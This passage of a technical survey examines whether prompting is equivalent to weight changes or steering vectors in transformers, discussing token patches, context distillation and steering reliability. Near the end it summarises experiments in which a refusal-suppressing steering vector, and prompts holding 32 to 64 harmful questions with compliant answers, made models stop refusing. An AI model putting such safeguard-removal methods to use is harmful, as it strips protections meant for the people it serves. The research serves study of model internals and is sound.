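The columns can be similar simply because both methods improve the answer. Let $g$ be the direction in which a small change to the result of the MLP's first multiplication raises the answer fastest. If the answer is too low, a gradient step on the query moves that result along $g$. The prompt moves it by $Ws$. When the prompt also raises the answer, $g \cdot Ws$ is positive, at least for small changes, so the two columns have positive similarity whatever process produced $Ws$. Training on the examples instead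 of the query should give a similar direction on average, because the same linear function generated both.

The size of the similarity does matter. With $g=(1,0)$, shifts of $Ws=(1.5,0)$ and $(1.5,2)$ raise the answer equally, but their similarities to $g$ are 1 and 0.6. A very high score would therefore be more informative than a positive one. To interpret it, we would need the score for unrelated updates in the same network. Dherin and colleagues describe no control with untrained weights, although their theorem gives a token patch for an untrained model too. Fine-tuning on examples from a different linear function would be another useful control. If alignment stayed high, it would have little to do with what the model learned from the prompt.

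### Attention and recurrent networks

Dherin and colleagues also present their comparison of attention with a recurrent network as a way to diagnose architectures. They attribute the weaker in-context learning of recurrent networks to implicit updates whose increments never settle, unlike those of attention.

The increments would support that explanation only if their size tracked how well a model learns, but Dherin and colleagues report them without the two models' regression errors. A network can also learn perfectly while its internal state keeps changing. For example, a recurrent network can solve regression problems with one input coordinate by keeping running totals of $x^2$ and $xy$. After the examples $(1,2)$, $(2,4)$ and $(3,6)$, its totals are $(1,2)$, then $(5,10)$, then $(14,28)$. The changes grow with each example, but dividing the second total by the first always gives the correct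 slope of 2. The diagnostic is therefore evidence about how the two architectures accumulate context, but not evidence for or against gradient descent.

### Telling algorithms apart in regression models

In models trained only on regression, gradient descent is one of several hypotheses, and each predicts a specific number. Given the earlier examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and a query of 3, one gradient step from a weight of 1, at a learning rate of 0.1, predicts 4.5. Ordinary least squares finds the best-fitting weight, 2, and predicts 6. Bayesian regression balances the examples against a prior centered on 0. If the prior and the noise both have variance 1, it estimates a weight of $10/(5+1)\approx 1.67$ and predicts 5.

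The results in this setting depend on the size of the model. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a trained single layer of linear attention matched one step of gradient descent. According to Shen and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues found that only small models behaved like gradient descent, while larger ones behaved like the optimal Bayesian method, which can be ordinary least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues thought that larger models do run gradient descent, but with an added transformation of the data. Ahn and colleagues, cited by Deutch and colleagues, concluded that preconditioned gradient descent is optimal under certain assumptions. Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix that corrects for inputs on different scales.

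That correction can make a large difference. Suppose the error curves steeply in one direction, with a second derivative of 5, and gently in another, with a second derivative of 0.05. A fixed learning rate has to stay below $2/5 = 0.4$, or the steep direction diverges. At that rate, each step removes at most 2% of the error in the gentle direction, so 12 steps leave at least 78% of it. Newton's method, a second-order method, uses the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives as its preconditioner and removes all the error in one step. A 12-layer transformer that did one plain gradient step per layer with a fixed learning rate would do badly on such problems. If a model solved them, we could rule out that hypothesis, but several others would remain possible.

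Such tests are possible because the researcher knows the task, the error and the candidate algorithms. They also concern a small algorithm inside the transformer that updates the weights of a linear function. Dai and colleagues compared prompting with gradient descent on the transformer's own weights, which is a different process with a far more complicated gradient. Deutch and colleagues warn that using one name for both has caused confusion. Evidence that a toy transformer fits a line by gradient descent supports the claim about the small algorithm, but it does not show that prompting resembles gradient descent on the transformer's own weights. Shen and colleagues add that the toy models train on the same kind of problem that researchers later test them on, while a language model has to acquire its ability to learn from prompts by training on ordinary text.

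### The same examples, different generalization

Recent studies have moved from similarity scores to comparing how models respond to new inputs after prompting or fine-tuning on the same data. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama3-8B pairs of whole numbers below 100, divided by a straight line into two classes with the meaningless labels "Baz" and "Rud". They used the same examples in the same order for prompting and fine-tuning, up to 200 per class, and tested the model on all 10,000 possible pairs.

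Accuracy rose at a similar speed and reached a similar level with both methods, but the mistakes differed. The prompted model was biased toward a dividing line along the diagonal, as if the question were which number is larger. When the true line was at 30 degrees, its answers implied a steeper one, and at 60 degrees they implied a shallower one. The fine-tuned model had a weaker version of this bias. The prompted model also tended to give a pair the same label as an example that shared one of its numbers.

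The order of the examples could override the task completely. When the prompt alternated strictly between the two classes, the model put every pair it was then asked to classify in the class that came next in the pattern, even if the prompt had already shown that pair with the other label. Longer patterns had little or no effect. This behavior is hard to explain as gradient descent on the examples, because a gradient computed from each example separately contains no information about the alternation.

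Confavreux and colleagues also found that, from the middle layers onward, fine-tuning made the activations for different inputs cluster in two opposite directions, one for each class. Prompting preserved more of the variety among the inputs. This clustering also appeared in Qwen3-8B, and it was milder when fine-tuning was limited to low-rank changes. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* reports a similar contrast on question answering, where the two methods produced very different internal structures. The evidence from the number task supports the view that models learn from the prompt, but counts against the view that this learning works like fine-tuning.

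The two methods differ much more on some tasks. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used Gemini 1.5 Flash and 3,600 training examples about fictional celebrities. For example, the model might see that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, and the test would ask who directed it. After fine-tuning on descriptions in which the name came first, accuracy on the reversed questions was near zero, because the model always preferred names it had seen in the answer position during training. When the whole dataset was in the prompt instead, accuracy was nearly perfect.

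Prompting had a smaller advantage in their other tests. They built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words, and wrote 2,200 short documents about it. Prompting did better than fine-tuning on reversed statements and simple deductions, but hardly better when the training data gave only one fact about a category. The fine-tuned models got some reversals right, perhaps because other statements in the documents supported the same conclusion. Fine-tuning improved when Lampinen and colleagues first had a model draw inferences from the data in its prompt, then added those inferences to the training set. In many cases the fine-tuned model then did better than the prompted one.

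A weight change that reproduces the prompt's answers therefore need not resemble the change produced by training on the same text. The token patch correctly answers a reversed question about a celebrity because it comes from a run with the relevant text in the prompt. Fine-tuning must produce one set of weights before anyone asks the question.

The results do not always favor prompting. Confavreux and colleagues cite one study in which prompting did better on tasks with implicit patterns, even though fine-tuning used more data, and another in which fine-tuning generalized better. Part of the disagreement comes from unequal comparisons. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, noted that earlier work had used models of different sizes for the two methods. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language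 Models*, still describe the earlier findings as "mixed and inconclusive". They propose formal languages as a test, because researchers can define exactly which strings belong to a language and make sure the model has not seen them in training.

### Retrieval, Bayesian conditioning or new learning

Part of the dispute is about the word "learning". Min and colleagues' result with random labels fits the view that a prompt only calls up existing abilities. It fits poorly with gradient descent, because repeated steps toward random labels should make a model's answers worse. In Xie and colleagues' Bayesian view, the examples help the model identify a task from its training. Dherin and colleagues contrast this kind of conditioning with true learning, but the contrast is not sharp. The Bayesian estimate of 1.67 in the regression example depends on the data and would move closer to the true weight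 with more data, which most statisticians would call learning.

The answer also depends on the model and its training. Wei and colleagues found that larger models learn switched labels. This is hard to explain as retrieval alone, because the switched labels contradict what the models learned before. Raventós and colleagues argue that genuine in-context learning emerges when the training data are diverse enough.

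The newer experiments suggest that retrieval and new learning occur together. No model could have retrieved the line between "Baz" and "Rud", or the relations among Lampinen and colleagues' invented words, from its training data. Yet the pull toward the diagonal and the tendency to continue an alternating pattern both look like habits from pretraining.

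## Whether a fixed vector or weight change can reproduce a prompt

A prompt that lists a few French words with their translations helps a model translate many other French words, so a fixed vector or weight change that replaces the prompt must do the same. Engineers would like such a replacement because the model would no longer need to process the prompt with every request. It would also make the weight updates in the theorems more like those in ordinary learning.

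The token-patch theorem supplies a weight change for each query. Write $v_x$ for the attention output of query $x$ without the prompt and $s_x$ for its shift. The theorem then guarantees that

- for every query $x$ (with $v_x$ not zero), there is a matrix $M$ with $Mv_x = Ws_x$.

A replacement for the prompt needs a stronger statement:

- there is a matrix $M$ such that, for every query $x$, $Mv_x = Ws_x$.

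The second statement does not follow from the first. Every room in a hotel has a key that opens it, but that doesn't mean one key opens every room. Some hotels have a master key, but only because someone designed the locks to accept one.

A prompt's behavior is reachable if one fixed intervention reproduces it over a stated range of queries. Dherin and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that no single fixed update can represent a context exactly in a general transformer block. Their review of earlier work is less careful, describing the model with "this weight adjustment" as matching the prompted model on new inputs, which is true only if someone recomputes the adjustment for each input. Goldwaser and colleagues state that their updates "do not immediately yield a global update" for every query.

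### Three queries that no single matrix fits

A fixed vector reproduces the attention output exactly only if the prompt shifts every query by the same amount. A fixed change to $W$ reproduces the MLP's first multiplication exactly only if the required change, $Ws$, is a linear function of $v$, meaning that doubling $v$ doubles the change and the change for the sum of two queries is the sum of their changes.

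Suppose that $W$ is the identity matrix, that no nonlinear function follows it, and that a prompt has these effects on three queries:

| Query $v$ | Prompt's shift $s$ | Best fixed vector adds | Best fixed matrix adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ | $(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ |
| $(0,1)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ | $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$ |
| $(1,1)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ | $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ |

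Each query has its own token patch, but no single matrix works for all three. A matrix that sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$ must, by linearity, send their sum, $(1,1)$, to $(1,1)$, but the prompt's shift for that query is zero.

The last two columns come from the least-squares formulas of Mazzawi and colleagues. The best vector is the average shift. The best matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

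The squared lengths of the three shifts add up to 2. The vector leaves a squared error of $\tfrac43$, or two-thirds of that total, and the matrix leaves $\tfrac23$, or one-third of it.

Adding the vector $(1,1)$ to the output and the matrix $-I$ to the weights reproduces the prompt's effect on all three queries exactly, because the prompt shifts each output by $(1,1) - v$. The patched weights are $W - I = 0$, so the layer ignores the query and always outputs $(1,1)$. The example is a crude model of a prompt that makes a model give the same answer to everything.

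The exact fit is unsurprising. In two dimensions, a matrix and a vector together have six adjustable numbers, and three queries with two entries each impose six conditions. Such a patch can match any shifts for any three queries that do not lie on one line. If a fourth query, $(2,0)$, had a shift of $(0,1)$, the same patch would add $(-1,1)$ to it and get the first entry wrong.

### Why a test needs held-out queries

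A fixed matrix can also match queries exactly, even if their shifts are random numbers. If the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, then for any choice of targets, some matrix sends each vector to its target. When $v$ has 32 entries, this allows an exact match for up to 32 independent queries.

The first two queries in the table are independent, and the matrix that swaps the two entries of a vector fits both. For the third query, $(1,1)$, this matrix adds $(1,1)$, although the prompt adds nothing, so the unpatched model would have given the right result. A patch can therefore match the prompt exactly on the queries used to compute it and do worse than no patch on the next one.

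So the error on the calibration queries (those used to compute the patch) is weak evidence of whether the patch can reproduce the prompt, unless there are many more of them than entries in $v$. A better test uses held-out queries that differ from the calibration queries in the ways that real requests differ from one another. Otherwise, the patch may reproduce the prompt's behavior only within the narrow range tested.

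### Why attention resists a fixed change

Whether one change can work for every query depends on how attention computes the shift. Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this for linear attention and, according to Dherin and colleagues, proved that standard architectures cannot convert the context exactly into weights. Chen's group then added bias terms to the attention layers to hold the context.

A one-dimensional example shows why changing a layer's existing weights can fail to reproduce a prompt. Let the query be a number $x$ in a linear attention layer with all weights set to 1. When the query attends to itself, its key, query and value are all $x$, so the layer outputs $x \cdot x \cdot x = x^3$. Adding a context token with key 1 and value 2 contributes $2x$, so the output becomes $x^3 + 2x$. Without the context token, any change to the layer's weights gives an output of the form $kx^3$.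 Matching the prompted output requires $k=3$ at $x=1$, where the target is 3, and $k=1.5$ at $x=2$, where the target is 12, so no single $k$ works for both queries. An extra parameter $B$ that adds $Bx$ to the output reproduces the context token's effect for every query when $B=2$.

Dherin and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpoint, since the MLP can absorb a context that the attention weights cannot. But the conversion that Chen and colleagues wanted had to hold for all queries, while the token patch holds for one. In the same example with $W=1$, the patch for the MLP is $2x/x^3 = 2/x^2$, which is 2 for the first query and ½ for the second, so the MLP also needs a different patch for each query.

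In a special case, a fixed weight change can reproduce a prompt's effect on every query. In their linear attention example, Dherin and colleagues simplify the query's contribution to itself from $x^3$ to $x$, so the patch is $2x/x = 2$ for every query. The regression example with hand-built attention weights works for the same reason. The stored sum over the context, multiplied by $W$, is the whole gradient step, so one fixed matrix works for every query.

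Ordinary attention, unlike linear attention, makes its weights sum to one, and this changes the form of the shift. A query with no context attends only to itself, so its output is its own value vector, $\nu_x$. With one context token, whose value vector is $\nu_c$, the query divides its attention. If the context token gets a share $\alpha$, the shift is

$$s = (1-\alpha)\,\nu_x + \alpha\,\nu_c - \nu_x = \alpha\,(\nu_c - \nu_x).$$

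If $\alpha$ were the same for every query, a fixed vector $\alpha\nu_c$ and a fixed matrix $-\alpha I$ acting on $\nu_x$ would reproduce the shift exactly. The three-query example is the extreme case, with $\alpha=1$ and $\nu_c=(1,1)$. But attention is designed to make $\alpha$ vary with the query. If a prompt gives the size of a cup in milliliters, a question about flour should draw on it heavily and a question about oven temperature hardly at all. How well a fixed change can reproduce a prompt's effect depends largely on how much $\alpha$ varies over the queries of interest, and the theorem does not bound that variation.

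### Thought patches on regression problems

Dherin and colleagues use the term "thought patch" for a single weight change fitted to many token patches. They tested one on a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. For a fixed prompt of examples, they computed the patch from 1, 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 calibration queries. They then compared the patched model without the prompt to the original model with the prompt, on both the calibration queries and 100 new ones.

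With few calibration queries, the patch fitted those queries but did badly on new ones. With more calibration queries, this gap narrowed, and the patched model's error on new queries approached that of the model with the prompt. In this setting, one weight change can replace a prompt across a range of queries.

This setting is favorable, though. The correct answer is a linear function of the query, which a fixed matrix can add. The queries also have only two coordinates, and without a prompt each query attends only to itself, so $v$ depends on just those two numbers. If the layers before the MLP only multiply, add and rescale, as they do in a standard design, the vectors $v$ for all possible queries lie in a space of a few dimensions, even if each has 32 entries, as in the ten-layer model from the same paper. A few well-chosen queries then nearly cover the vectors the patch could receive,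 and the held-out queries are not very different from the calibration set. Queries in ordinary text vary in far more ways.

### Thought patches in a language model

Mazzawi and colleagues applied the idea to Gemma 3 1B, with a vector as well as a matrix in each block. They ran the original model with the instruction and recorded the attention outputs at every layer. They then ran the patched model without the instruction and, starting from the first layer, fitted each layer's vector and matrix to the remaining differences in those outputs. Each fit started from the output of the layers already patched, so later layers could correct some of the earlier errors. Both runs included the model's answer so that the same tokens could be compared.

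The table gives the scores for the model with the instruction and for the patched model without it.

| Task | Original model with instruction | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Add three single-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Multiply three single-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a French word (similarity score) | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate a Spanish word (similarity score) | 98.4 | 95.0 |
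| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Rewrite a toxic sentence (share still toxic) | 6.7% | 6.2% |

Ten examples were enough for addition, multiplication, translation and detoxification. On toxic sentences, the patched model removed toxicity as well as the prompted one did, but its rewrites scored lower on similarity in meaning to the reference versions (62.2 against 68.1).

In the arithmetic test, the researchers checked each patch on 20 new problems after each of ten steps and reported the best accuracy. Picking the best step by its test score makes the result look better than it would for a patch chosen in advance. The translation scores measure similarity in meaning to the correct word rather than accuracy, because several translations may be acceptable.

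The formula for the best matrix has a unique solution only if there are at least as many calibration tokens as entries in $v$. For Gemma 3 1B, $v$ has 1,152 entries, while ten short prompts probably contain a few hundred tokens. Many matrices would then fit the calibration data perfectly, and the solver, rather than the prompt, would determine which one is used. The patch's success on new inputs is therefore an experimental finding, which the theorem behind this procedure does not guarantee.

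The clearest failure was on country capitals. Gemma can already name many capitals, so the instruction only has to specify what to do with a country's name. But accuracy fell from 79% to 47.6% when a patch computed from five examples replaced the instruction. Five examples may be too few, since the patch also has to work for a hundred countries it was not fitted to.

### New facts and reworded questions

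Mazzawi and colleagues then tested the model on information it could not have learned in training. The prompt contained an invented dictionary of 1 to 32 keys and values, and the model had to return the value for a key. With the dictionary in the prompt, it was always right.

Each patch was computed from questions in a few fixed wordings, such as "the value of [entry] is", which the model was asked to complete. The patched model then answered questions in those wordings and in new ones, such as one asking what the dictionary stores under a key.

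| Dictionary size | Patched model, same wordings | Patched model, new wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

The drop in accuracy from the left column to the right shows that much of what the patch stored was tied to particular sentences, so the left column alone does not establish that it stored the dictionary. The patch did store something more general, because accuracy in the right column is still above the 3% or so expected from random guessing among 32 values. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting and think that better regularization, which penalizes large weight changes, may reduce it.

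The theorem holds for any question, so for every rewording there is a token patch that makes the model return the right value, but the patch may differ between rewordings. The fixed patch fails on many of them. How reachable the dictionary is therefore depends on whether the stated range covers three question templates or the ways people actually ask.

### One vector for a whole task

Fixed vectors have worked well for prompts that demonstrate a simple task. Hendel and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed the examples from a model's prompt and inserted a task vector instead, the model gave answers similar to those it gave with the examples. Todd and colleagues (2024) took function vectors from particular attention heads and found that they triggered the task even in contexts unlike the ones they came from.

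In *Implicit In-context Learning*, Li, Xu and colleagues replace the examples altogether. They run the model on each example separately, collect the activations at its last token, and average them into a context vector. When the model processes a new input, they mix the context vector with the model's own activations and add the result to the residual stream. They set the mixture's coefficients, about a dozen in all, by minimizing the model's error on the answers in the same examples, with some random noise added.

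An averaged context vector saves memory because the model doesn't have to store the examples. To reuse a prompt, a model normally stores a key and a value vector for each token at every layer. For 1,000 tokens, vectors of 4,096 entries and 32 layers, this takes $2 \times 1000 \times 4096 \times 32$, or about 262 million numbers. The averaged vector removes the factor of 1,000. Li and colleagues report matching the accuracy of prompting with examples while using only the computing resources needed to prompt without them. The coefficients also worked with new examples of the same task. They tested only standard classification tasks on small and medium-sized models, and expect that harder tasks may need a more complicated design.

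Their mixture is more flexible than a steering vector because it can also scale down the model's own activation. This is close to the formula for ordinary attention with a constant share $\alpha$, in which the context contributes a fixed vector and the query's own value shrinks. The coefficients correspond to $\alpha$, but the researchers fit them to data instead of deriving them from the attention weights.

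A single vector can succeed in a real model, even though one left two-thirds of the shift unexplained in the three-query example, because real models have many nonlinear functions after the first multiplication and that example had none. For example, a unit might compute $\max(0,\, v + g - 1)$, where the query $v$ is 0 or 1 and $g$ is a constant added for every query. With $g=0$, the output is 0 for both queries. With $g=1$, the output equals $v$, so adding the same constant for every query has made the output depend on the query.

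A task vector probably works in a similar way. The model can already translate French, so the examples only have to indicate that translation is wanted. A fixed signal can do this, and the later layers then produce the translation. The model has no existing skill that covers an invented dictionary, so the intervention has to supply the entries themselves in a form that the later layers can look up by key. This would explain why the same method reproduced an instruction to add numbers with ten examples but lost so much on a dictionary of 32 entries, although differences in task difficulty may also have contributed.

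The success of task vectors also provides evidence about the shift that the theorem does not. The token patch exists for both translation prompts and nonsense, so only an experiment can show that the shifts for many different words in a translation task have enough in common for one vector to replace them.

### Training an intervention to imitate the prompt

A task vector usually acts at a single position, but an instruction about tone has to influence a long answer. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) examined how such an instruction affects each token of the answer. They generated a response with the instruction in the prompt, then ran the model on that response with and without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other.

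A steering vector of constant strength can reproduce this difference only if the difference has the same direction and length at every token. The length clearly varies. In layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic shifted some tokens strongly and barely affected others, and the researchers saw similar patterns for other traits and models. They think a constant direction is a reasonable assumption if the model represents a trait as a single direction, but do not expect it to hold for every instruction.

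They therefore kept the single direction and let the strength vary. If $a$ is the activation at a token, their intervention changes it to

$$a + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot a + c)\; z.$$

The vector $z$ is the direction of the trait, $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and the vector $w$ and the number $c$ determine how strongly to steer each token. All four are fixed after training. When $w \cdot a + c$ is positive, the intervention adds $\alpha z w^{\top} a$, which is the effect of a rank-one weight edit, and $\alpha c z$, which is a constant steering vector. At other tokens, the maximum is zero, so the intervention adds nothing.

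Heyman and Vandeputte trained their steering interventions either to match the prompted model's activations or to make the prompted model's response more probable. The second method does not require the activations to match, and it sometimes worked better for traits that a single direction described poorly. On three benchmarks, the trained interventions beat existing steering methods, especially in comparisons limited to coherent text, and they did well against prompting on two of the three.

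These interventions are not strictly failed or successful copies of a prompt. The researchers could also train only on responses in which prompting had worked, because they wanted a method that might do better than the prompt, and an intervention that does better than the prompt no longer reproduces it.

Training can also change the model's weights. In context distillation, a model first answers many queries with a prompt in place. Training then adjusts the weights until the model gives nearly the same probabilities for the next token without the prompt. In symbols, it looks for weights $\theta$ that make

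$$\sum_x \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid C, x)\;\|\;p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

small, where $C$ is the prompt, $x$ runs over the training queries, and KL is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This is the stronger of the two statements at the start, with an approximate match in place of an exact one and a sample of queries in place of all of them.

Successful distillation shows that one set of weights can reproduce the prompt's effect on the training queries, and testing on held-out queries shows how far the result extends. The identity does not help explain this success, because it also holds for prompts whose effects vary so much from query to query that no modest weight change could capture them. Distillation may also change the attention weights or spread the change over every layer, so the result need not look like a combination of token patches. A failure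 to distill would not contradict the theorem, which does not cover weights shared across queries.

To make thought patches, Mazzawi and colleagues use the token-patch equation to set the targets for each layer, where distillation would use the model's final probabilities. But they also fit parameters to a sample of queries, with batches, a learning rate and a penalty that they can adjust. Their good results are evidence about the fit, just as distillation results are evidence about training.

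### Moving a token in place of adding one

Another way to remove a prompt is to change the activation of an existing token. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked when adding a vector to the last input token's activation gives the same attention output as adding a new token to the prompt. They considered a single attention head and held all other activations fixed.

Suppose the last input token has an attention score of 1 before normalization, and the added prompt token would have a score of 3. If their value vectors are $\nu_n$ and $\nu_p$, together they contribute $\nu_n + 3\nu_p$ with a total score of 4. One token can make the same contribution if its score becomes 4 and its value becomes $(\nu_n + 3\nu_p)/4$. Zhu and Zhu prove that some vector achieves this, provided that one can raise or lower the token's score for this query without changing its value.

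A different query may give each token a score of 1. The single token should then have a score of 2 and the value $(\nu_n + \nu_p)/2$, but its activation has already been set for the first query. The match holds only if the new query leaves the relevant scores in the same proportions. Zhu and Zhu show that if queries and keys have $d_k$ entries, the query changes that preserve the match form a space of $d_k - 1$ or $d_k - 2$ dimensions. Almost any change to the query has some component outside this space, so the match is rarely exact. The error grows at most in proportion to the size of that component.

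Longer prompts make this worse because each additional token can have a key that points in a new direction, and each new direction may remove one more dimension from the space of safe changes. With enough tokens, the match may hold only for queries that the attention head does not distinguish. Steering more tokens with the same vector does not help, because those tokens have their own keys.

Zhu and Zhu checked this on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B. As they added prompt tokens or steered more tokens, the space of safe changes shrank and the error in the attention output generally rose. The checks used the model's real attention, including the normalization and position information that the proofs leave out. The result applies to one layer at a time, and they do not claim that a full model would behave the same way.

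They also tried steering only the start of the answer, using vectors computed the usual way, by averaging differences. On four models and five tasks, steering one to five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the model's other abilities. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting final answers in a box, while steering was stronger on safety and on giving answers in plain text. So the two methods can achieve some of the same things, but a vector that is good at producing a behavior does not necessarily reproduce the full effect of the prompt for it.

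The effect continues after the steering stops. The changed activations might keep influencing later tokens through attention, or the first few words of the answer might sustain the effect, since the model reads its own output. Zhu and Zhu's experiments do not separate these possibilities. If the second is right, an intervention that matches the prompted model only at the beginning of the answer might be enough to replace a prompt for some tasks.

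### Whether a prompt can reproduce a steered state

In the other direction, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that there is almost never a prompt that would put an ordinary model in the same state as a steered one.

The core argument is that prompts can produce only countably many activation vectors, because prompts are strings of tokens and each gives one vector at a given layer and position. Activation space is continuous, so when a steering vector moves an activation, the probability that it lands exactly on one of those vectors is zero.

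This is easy to accept for a random vector, but researchers compute real steering vectors from the model's own activations. The proof therefore treats the distance between the steered activation and a prompt's activation as a function of the model's weights. If the MLP's nonlinear function is smooth enough, as GELU is, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only for a negligible set of them. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one choice of weights for which the distance is nonzero. Someone could choose a vector that matches a prompt's activation at one token, but the match almost surely breaks at the next. The results assume that training began from randomly drawn weights.

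The theorem rules out only exact matches. A steering vector with a length of one billionth would also move the activation off every listed point, but nobody could tell the steered model from the original. Prompts could reproduce the steered model's behavior even though, in the theorem's sense, they could not reach its states. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close a prompt can come for later work.

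Real computers also store activations with limited precision, which the theorem does not cover. A vector of 1,152 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most $2^{18{,}432}$ values. A vocabulary of $2^{18}$ tokens, about the size of Gemma's, allows the same number of 1,024-token prompts, $2^{18 \times 1024}$. Longer prompts outnumber the possible vectors, so some must share an activation, and we can no longer show by counting alone that no prompt produces a steered state. However, the researchers found that their experimental results held for a model with weights rounded to 4 bits.

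The experiments used small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with one steering vector that suppresses refusals and another that gives the model an "evil" persona. A search procedure tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, in order, and kept the one whose activation matched. It recovered the original prompt every time from ordinary activations but failed at the first token when the activations were steered. Choosing the nearest token at each position instead usually gave back the original prompt, and the model responded to it normally.

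This is better evidence than the theorem, because every prompt of the same length that the search found produced states some distance from the steered ones. It does not cover longer prompts, which Mishra and colleagues tested by putting up to 64 examples of harmful questions with compliant answers before the test question. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it does under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

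The prompt and the steering vector thus led to similar behavior through different internal states. This undercuts the paper's broader wording, which sometimes treats steered behavior as something no prompt can produce. The search failed only to find a prompt that produced the same activations. The paper's more careful point is that success with steering does not by itself show that a user could get the same result by typing, and the converse is also uncertain.

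Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that prompts and steering both change how strongly a model believes in a concept. In their Bayesian account, steering changes the starting belief and examples add evidence. Mishra and colleagues object that prompting and steering produce different internal states. Both can be right, since two models may assign the same probability to a concept and have quite different activations. If so, a fixed vector might replace a prompt for changing that belief, even where it cannot reproduce everything else the prompt does.

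## Whether the equivalence predicts which behaviors can be steered

A fixed steering vector can replace some prompts but not others, and engineers usually have to try it to find out. The theorems don't settle the question in advance. They show that a prompt has the same effect as a set of weight changes that includes a change to each block's last bias. Changing that bias is the same as adding a steering vector, but it is only part of the set, so it doesn't follow that a steering vector can produce any behavior that a prompt can.

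Dherin and colleagues suggest that steering vectors act on the mechanism a model uses to adapt to its context. If that were right, we might expect prompting and steering to succeed and fail on the same behaviors, though Dherin and colleagues do not explicitly draw this conclusion.

### From prompting to steering

The bias change produces only part of the effect, and the matrix change has to produce the rest. A vector added before the MLP instead of after it can produce both parts.

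A harder problem is that the vector is specific to one token. For any single token, a suitable steering vector always exists. It is the last block's output with the prompt minus its output without the prompt, and adding it to the unprompted output reproduces the next-token probabilities exactly, whatever the prompt was. If that counted as steering, every prompted behavior would be steerable, and the term would not distinguish behaviors that respond well from those that hardly respond. Engineers want one vector, chosen in advance, that changes the model's behavior over many requests and whole answers.

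The vector also arrives too late to be a prediction, since computing it takes a run with the prompt.

### What a prediction would need

For one vector to work on many queries, the prompt has to shift those queries in similar ways. Suppose an instruction to be polite shifts two queries by $(1,0.2)$ and $(1,-0.2)$, while a prompt containing a dictionary shifts them by $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$. The average shift is $(1,0)$ in both cases, so both prompts give the same steering vector. It is a good substitute for the politeness instruction and a bad one for the dictionary. One way to measure the difference is the share of the shifts' total squared length that the average accounts for:

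$$R = \frac{\|\bar s\|^2}{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \|s_i\|^2}.$$

Here $\bar s$ is the average of the shifts $s_1,\dots,s_n$. $R$ is 1 when all the shifts are identical and 0 when they cancel out. It is 0.96 for the politeness instruction and 0.1 for the dictionary.

The theorems help somewhat here because the shift is well defined and measurable. But they put no lower limit on $R$.

The behavior also has to respond steadily as the vector gets longer, because engineers set the strength of steering by multiplying the vector by a number $\lambda$. The identity applies only at full strength, $\lambda = 1$, where the output equals the prompted one. Suppose that steering changes one model's score for some answer by $\max(0, 2\lambda-1)$ and another model's score by $\max(0,\lambda) - 2\max(0,\lambda-1)$. Both changes are 0 without steering and 1 at full strength, so the token patches are exact in both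 models. At double strength, $\lambda = 2$, the first score has risen by 3 and the second has returned to its unsteered value.

Finally, the effect has to last for the whole answer. Goldwaser and colleagues recompute their patches for every token, so the accuracy of those patches doesn't show what a single fixed vector would do over that length. Early mistakes can also affect everything after them, because the model reads its own output.

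### Steering one-token answers

Researchers at first judged steering vectors mostly by their average effect, which can hide many failures. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on individual inputs. They used 40 datasets of two-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality or goals, such as whether it prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. They built the steering vectors by contrastive activation addition, which pairs each question with the answer that shows the behavior and with the other answer, then averages the difference between the two activations across questions.

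They then added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how much the model favored the target answer by subtracting the other answer's logit from the target's. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits these differences as strength increases. If the average difference is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 at strength 0 and 2 at strength 1, the steerability is 1.5.

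In every dataset, steerability varied widely from one input to the next. For several behaviors, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Part of the variation was unrelated to the behavior. Even though the researchers had balanced the answers when they built the vectors, the models were often easier to steer toward "Yes" than "No", or toward one of the letters "A" and "B" than the other, and the easier letter differed between datasets.

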